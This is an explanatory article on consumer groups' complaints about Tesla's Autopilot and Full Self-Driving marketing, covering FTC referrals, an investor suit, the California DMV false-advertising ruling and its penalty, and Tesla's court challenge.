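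Tesla also pointed to its warnings. Drivers had to accept an agreement before first using Autosteer, and a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched it on. Under FTC policy, a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later, so these warnings cannot undo a misleading sale. They are a much better answer to the charge that advertising changed how people drove, because a driver who sees the message on every trip can hardly have missed it. But the cars then let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time, which may have taught them that the message was a formality.

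For the third premise, the groups relied largely on videos of Tesla owners eating with both hands, sitting in the back seat or apparently asleep while Autopilot drove. They concluded that these people were "clearly misinformed". Some may have been, but others may have known they were breaking the rules, which would explain why they filmed it. Police arrested one California driver for riding in the back seat, and he cited Musk's claims to justify himself. His case is more direct evidence, although people under arrest have a reason to blame someone else.

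The three deaths don't prove that Tesla's marketing deceived drivers either. Joshua Brown, who died at Williston, often posted videos of himself driving hands-free, so he knew the system well from experience, though we don't know what he thought of its limits. The driver who died in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit a truck at 68 mph, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last eight seconds. The groups wrote that he and the driver in the California barrier crash might still be alive had they understood that Autopilot needed constant attention, but the groups had no evidence of what either man believed.

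Musk gave analysts a different explanation in May 2018, saying the issue was "more one of complacency, like we get used to it". The groups took this as an admission that customers lacked clear information. But complacency can affect a driver who knows the rules and stops watching because the car has handled the same road many times. A 2015 NHTSA study that the groups cited similarly found that some people in partly automated cars put a side task ahead of driving. If most of the crashes happened this way, honest advertising would have prevented few of them, and the safety demands that Consumer Watchdog made in 2016 would have done more good.

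### The investors' lawsuit

In December 2025, Tesla won a case about some of the same claims. Two pension funds for public employees in Oakland County had sued the company and Musk for securities fraud, alleging that both had misled investors from 2019 to 2023 about the safety, capability and timing of Tesla's self-driving technology. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

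The judges found that the funds had not adequately alleged a false statement. Tesla had told people that its technology required "a fully attentive driver", so the court understood Musk's safety claims to mean that drivers are safer with the technology than without it. Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives", but had also said he still had to intervene. At least four of his eight predictions about timing were opinions, and the funds had not shown that he didn't believe them. The Ninth Circuit also found no strong sign of fraudulent intent or deliberate recklessness, which investors must allege in detail. It later refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

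The ruling gives Tesla only limited help. It came before any trial of the evidence and sets no precedent. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and it considers what an advertisement conveys to car buyers, who are unlikely to have read Tesla's risk warnings to investors. The judges did not discuss the names "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving", which the California DMV found misleading under state law two weeks later. But the court did read Musk's claims together with Tesla's disclaimers, which is how Tesla would want the FTC to read its advertising.

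### What happened at the FTC

When the groups filed their complaint in 2018, an FTC spokesman would not say whether the agency would investigate, but said it took all such letters seriously.

On 17 October 2018 Jonathan Morrison, then NHTSA's chief counsel and by 2026 its head, sent Musk a cease-and-desist letter about Tesla's claim that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. Morrison wrote that the test results could not support such a ranking, and that NHTSA would ask the FTC to investigate whether the claim was unfair or deceptive. Tesla replied two weeks later that it disagreed. The transparency group Plainsite made the letters public in August 2019, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The FTC declined to comment. Tesla still had the claim on its website that week, according to CNN's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019).

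The referral lends little support to the groups' complaint because it concerned crash protection, not Autopilot. It does show that NHTSA thought Tesla's safety advertising went too far. The agency had made a similar objection in 2013, when Tesla claimed 5.4 stars for the Model S on a five-star scale.

In August 2021 two Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, asked the FTC's new chair, Lina Khan, to investigate the marketing of both Autopilot and FSD. *Blumenthal & Markey Call for FTC Investigation Into Tesla's Misleading Advertising*, a press release from Blumenthal's office, shows that their argument was close to the groups' own. They cited at least 11 deaths in crashes with Autopilot on and a 2019 Tesla video titled "Full Self-Driving" that had more than 18 million views. The press release does not mention the groups' complaints, and there is no evidence that those complaints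 prompted the senators to write.

As of December 2026, the FTC is not known to have taken any public action against Tesla over its Autopilot or FSD marketing. The agency can investigate without announcing it, so it may have looked into the complaints and gone no further.

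## California's false-advertising case and its outcome

On 30 May 2018, the two groups wrote to the California DMV's director, Jean Shiomoto, citing Regulation 228.28, "Statements About Autonomous Technology", which had taken effect earlier that year. They argued that the regulation forbids a manufacturer to describe a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition, and that Level 2 Teslas did not meet it, so Tesla could not lawfully sell them as self-driving. They repeated this argument in the Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019).

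The groups argued that a company could deceive buyers without mentioning the SAE levels, by advertising a Level 2 car as doing what only a Level 3 car can do. They pointed out that other manufacturers also sold Level 2 cars, but mostly described the features as "driver assistance" or "active safety" and never called the cars self-driving.

The weak point in the case is the rule's word "describe". Tesla's website said that its current features did not make the car autonomous, so on a narrow reading the company had obeyed the rule. In 2018, Consumer Watchdog read the word more broadly, as also covering statements "leading people to believe" that a car is autonomous. The complaint about the names depends on this broader reading, which again raises the question of what buyers believe.

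The second letter, dated 25 July 2019, went to Steve Gordon, the incoming director, with a copy to the governor's chief of staff. Jason Levine and Adam Scow complained that the department had failed to act on the first request and that a third driver had since died. They asked for an investigation but proposed no penalty. They also said they would ask the state's attorney general to investigate under two general consumer-protection laws.

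### From review to accusation

The DMV confirmed on 17 May 2021 that it was reviewing Tesla's advertising under the state regulation on describing cars as autonomous, but would not say when the review had begun (Krisher and Dazio, 2021, *California opens probe into whether Tesla's 'full self-driving' option is the real*). There is no evidence that the groups' letters prompted the review. The groups had cited the same regulation, but it was the department's own rule and the obvious one to apply to an option called "Full Self-Driving".

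On 28 July 2022 the department filed two accusations, one against each of Tesla's licences. The one against the dealer licence, the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), does not cite regulation 228.28. The department relied on broader advertising law instead:

- Section 11713(a) of the Vehicle Code, on untrue or misleading statements in advertisements.
- Section 260.00 of Title 13 of the state's regulations, on advertised statements that have no basis in fact.
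- Section 1770(a)(5) of the Civil Code, on claiming that goods have characteristics they lack. This was one of the two laws that the groups had wanted the attorney general to apply.

A fourth provision, section 11705(a)(10) of the Vehicle Code, let the department discipline a dealer for such conduct. These laws did not require the department to show that Tesla had explicitly called a car autonomous. The department still used the groups' central comparison, alleging that Tesla's labels presented the cars as autonomous vehicles when they could not operate as such.

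The department cited advertisements from five dates between 28 May 2021 and 12 July 2022, mostly on Tesla's website. It objected to both product names and to a sentence about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also quoted a passage promising that if an owner got in and said nothing, the car would check the owner's calendar, drive to the likely destination, drop the owner at the entrance and park itself. The accusation does not include Elon Musk's interviews and tweets, which take up much of the groups' 2019 letter.

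The department asked that Tesla's dealer licence be suspended or revoked, and that anyone who had lost money receive restitution. Its spokesperson described a milder aim to the press, saying that if the department won, it would ask that Tesla warn buyers about the features' limits and educate drivers better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022).

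The department's later announcements date the accusations to November 2023, which seems to contradict this history. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that the department filed an amended version that month, which probably explains the date. The case numbers did not change. The later date makes Tesla look more responsive, because the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" appeared within months of the amended accusations but well over a year after the original ones.

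### Tesla's defences and the judge's answers

Tesla (2023) filed a notice of defence that December, with objections to the amended accusation, and then tried to have the case dismissed. Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge at the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, refused in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). She agreed with the department's lawyer, Greg Call, that the department should first have the chance to present its evidence. She did not decide at that stage whether the advertising was misleading.

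The department presented its evidence in Oakland from 21 to 25 July 2025. Cox sent it a proposed decision against Tesla on 20 November, which became public on 16 December (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*). The most detailed press account of her reasoning is Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which quotes the decision repeatedly, though its commentary is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing.

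Cox found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not find "Autopilot" to be "unambiguously false", which leaves some room for Tesla's comparison with aircraft, where an autopilot still needs a pilot. But she placed the name in an unlawful tradition of using "ambiguity to mislead consumers while maintaining some level of deniability". A reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

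Tesla's main defence was that it had "clearly and consistently" told buyers that the cars required supervision, as its lawyer put it in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The department had already argued in 2022 that a disclaimer contradicting a misleading label is itself misleading and "does not cure the violation". Cox's findings on the names mean that the disclaimers failed as a defence, and her remark about deniability suggests why. A company that chooses an ambiguous name can point to the innocent meaning whenever someone complains, while buyers continue to understand the name the other way.

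Tesla also argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reports a similar argument, that "self-driving" was "aspirational". This defence is somewhat persuasive for the product name, because Tesla did say that full self-driving would come later. It is much weaker for the sentence about trips with no action by the driver. Tesla called that sentence a statement of future intent too, but Cox noted that the company had written it in the present tense. Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, an awkward defence because the product cost $12,000 in 2022.

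The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and that Tesla said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval". Tesla objected that the department had never told it the names might be a problem. The groups' letters partly support Tesla, since they show that the department received complaints about Autopilot in 2018 and 2019 and took no public action for years. But the letters and the press releases about them were public, so Tesla could have known that the name was in dispute.

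The dates in the accusation weaken this defence further. The earliest advertisement it cites is from 28 May 2021, eleven days after the department confirmed to the Associated Press that it was reviewing Tesla's marketing. Whatever Tesla had assumed before then, it could hardly treat a public review as approval. Cox's specific answer on this point is not reported, but the ruling went against Tesla despite the defence.

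Tesla claimed that the state's rules on advertising autonomous vehicles violated the First Amendment by restricting "truthful and nonmisleading" speech. Its challenge to those rules suggests that the amended accusation may have added regulation 228.28 to the case. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so this defence fails if the names mislead, and Cox decided that they do.

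At the July 2025 hearing, Tesla also argued that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, barred the department from trying the matter before an administrative judge (*Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising*, Daily Journal, 2025). This argument concerns who may decide the case, so it could hold even if the advertising was misleading.

After the ruling, Tesla complained that this was a case "where not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Cox relied instead on the advertisements and on surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims, and asked what a reasonable person could believe. That is a sensible way to judge advertising, because a few customers, happy or unhappy, would not show what most buyers understood.

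The absence of customers mattered more for restitution. Cox refused to order it because the case had not established any measurable financial loss and calculating the losses would be impractical. Some owners who had paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for FSD were suing Tesla separately, but nobody in the DMV case had shown how much of that price was due to the name.

### The penalty

Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called such a suspension "draconian", but she saw no reason to think the company would stop misleading the public without one. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

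| Licence | Cox's proposal | Department's decision | Outcome by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 30-day suspension | Suspension permanently stayed | Tesla kept building cars |
| Dealer | 30-day suspension | Suspension only if Tesla failed to address its use of "Autopilot" | Tesla dropped the name in its California marketing and kept selling cars |

Gordon said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance" to fix the problem. The threatened suspension of Tesla's dealer licence was still substantial. Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month. Many customers would probably have waited out a suspension, but California accounted for about 11 percent of the company's worldwide deliveries.

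The department announced that Tesla had 60 days to comply, but Transport Topics and the Daily Dot reported 90. Both figures could be right if Tesla had 60 days to change its marketing and the suspension could not begin until 90 days had passed. The department has not publicly explained the difference. On 17 February 2026, it announced that Tesla had complied. This was 63 days after the decision and the first working day after a 60-day deadline would have expired.

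Condon (2026) reported in *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* that the department believed Tesla had stopped misleading drivers. In its announcement, the department credited Tesla with avoiding the suspension of both licences. But only the dealer licence was still at risk by then, because the department had permanently stayed the other suspension in December.

### Whether "(Supervised)" is enough

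The California DMV's condition in December concerned only the word "Autopilot". The department treated the problem with "Full Self-Driving" as already solved, because Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. It described this as a change "to clarify that driver supervision is required".

Buyers who might have assumed the car needs no supervision can now learn from the new name itself, rather than from smaller type further down the page, that a person has to watch it. FSD also does far more of the driving than Autopilot did, so "self-driving, supervised" describes it more fairly than "Full Self-Driving Capability" described the product on sale in 2021.

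Cox's reasoning is harder to satisfy because she found the phrase "Full Self-Driving" false, and Tesla still uses it. The department argued in 2022 that contradictory wording does not cure a misleading label, and "(Supervised)" arguably contradicts "Full". Cox knew about the new name when she wrote her decision. According to Electrek, she thought it would be no burden on Tesla to revise its advertising again and make plain that the cars still need a driver.

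That remark is not a finding that the new name is illegal, however. The department had accused Tesla over advertisements from 2021 and 2022, before the new name existed, and it has brought no known case over "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". If it wanted to bring one, it could use another law that California's legislature passed during the Tesla case. That law bans misleading consumers into thinking a car is more autonomous than it is.

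### Reactions to the ruling

Consumer Watchdog is not known to have commented publicly on the December 2025 ruling. Other critics, worried about FSD, rallied outside the hearing office on the first day of the July hearing, where a speaker or sign blamed Tesla's "lies" for 58 deaths, according to *CA DMV claims Tesla misled drivers on Autopilot capabilities* (Phan, 2025). That report does not link Consumer Watchdog or the Center for Auto Safety to the rally or the figure. State senator Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the transportation committee, had called the accusations "extremely concerning" in 2022.

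The groups got much of what they had requested in 2018 and 2019, though it took more than seven years. They had asked for an investigation and an end to misleading statements. The department investigated, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot", the name the groups had objected to most in their letters, in its California marketing. The department's condition did not cover Musk's public statements, and it let Tesla keep using the words "self-driving". It also did not address the groups' complaint that the cars themselves misled drivers by letting them take their hands off the wheel for long periods.

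### Tesla's court challenge

Tesla complied with the decision but also sued to overturn it. In a filing dated 13 February 2026, four days before the department announced that the company had complied, Tesla called the ruling "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). It wants the right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" again. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate an order that "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser.

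Tesla is largely repeating arguments that Cox rejected. In its lawsuit (case number 26STCP00629), the company claims the department never proved that any California consumers were actually confused, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla also says that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the features did not make the car autonomous. The argument about confusion depends on whether the law requires proof that real buyers were confused, or only that the advertising was likely to confuse them.

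Winning its challenge to the DMV's decision would do little for the Autopilot name in the short run, since Tesla no longer sells a package by that name in the United States. The false-advertising finding may matter more to the company. Electrek expected it to help customers pursuing a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims. But on 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the order that had allowed California customers to bring such claims as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). That was a separate case and did not overturn the DMV's decision. As of December 2026, no ruling on Tesla's challenge is known.
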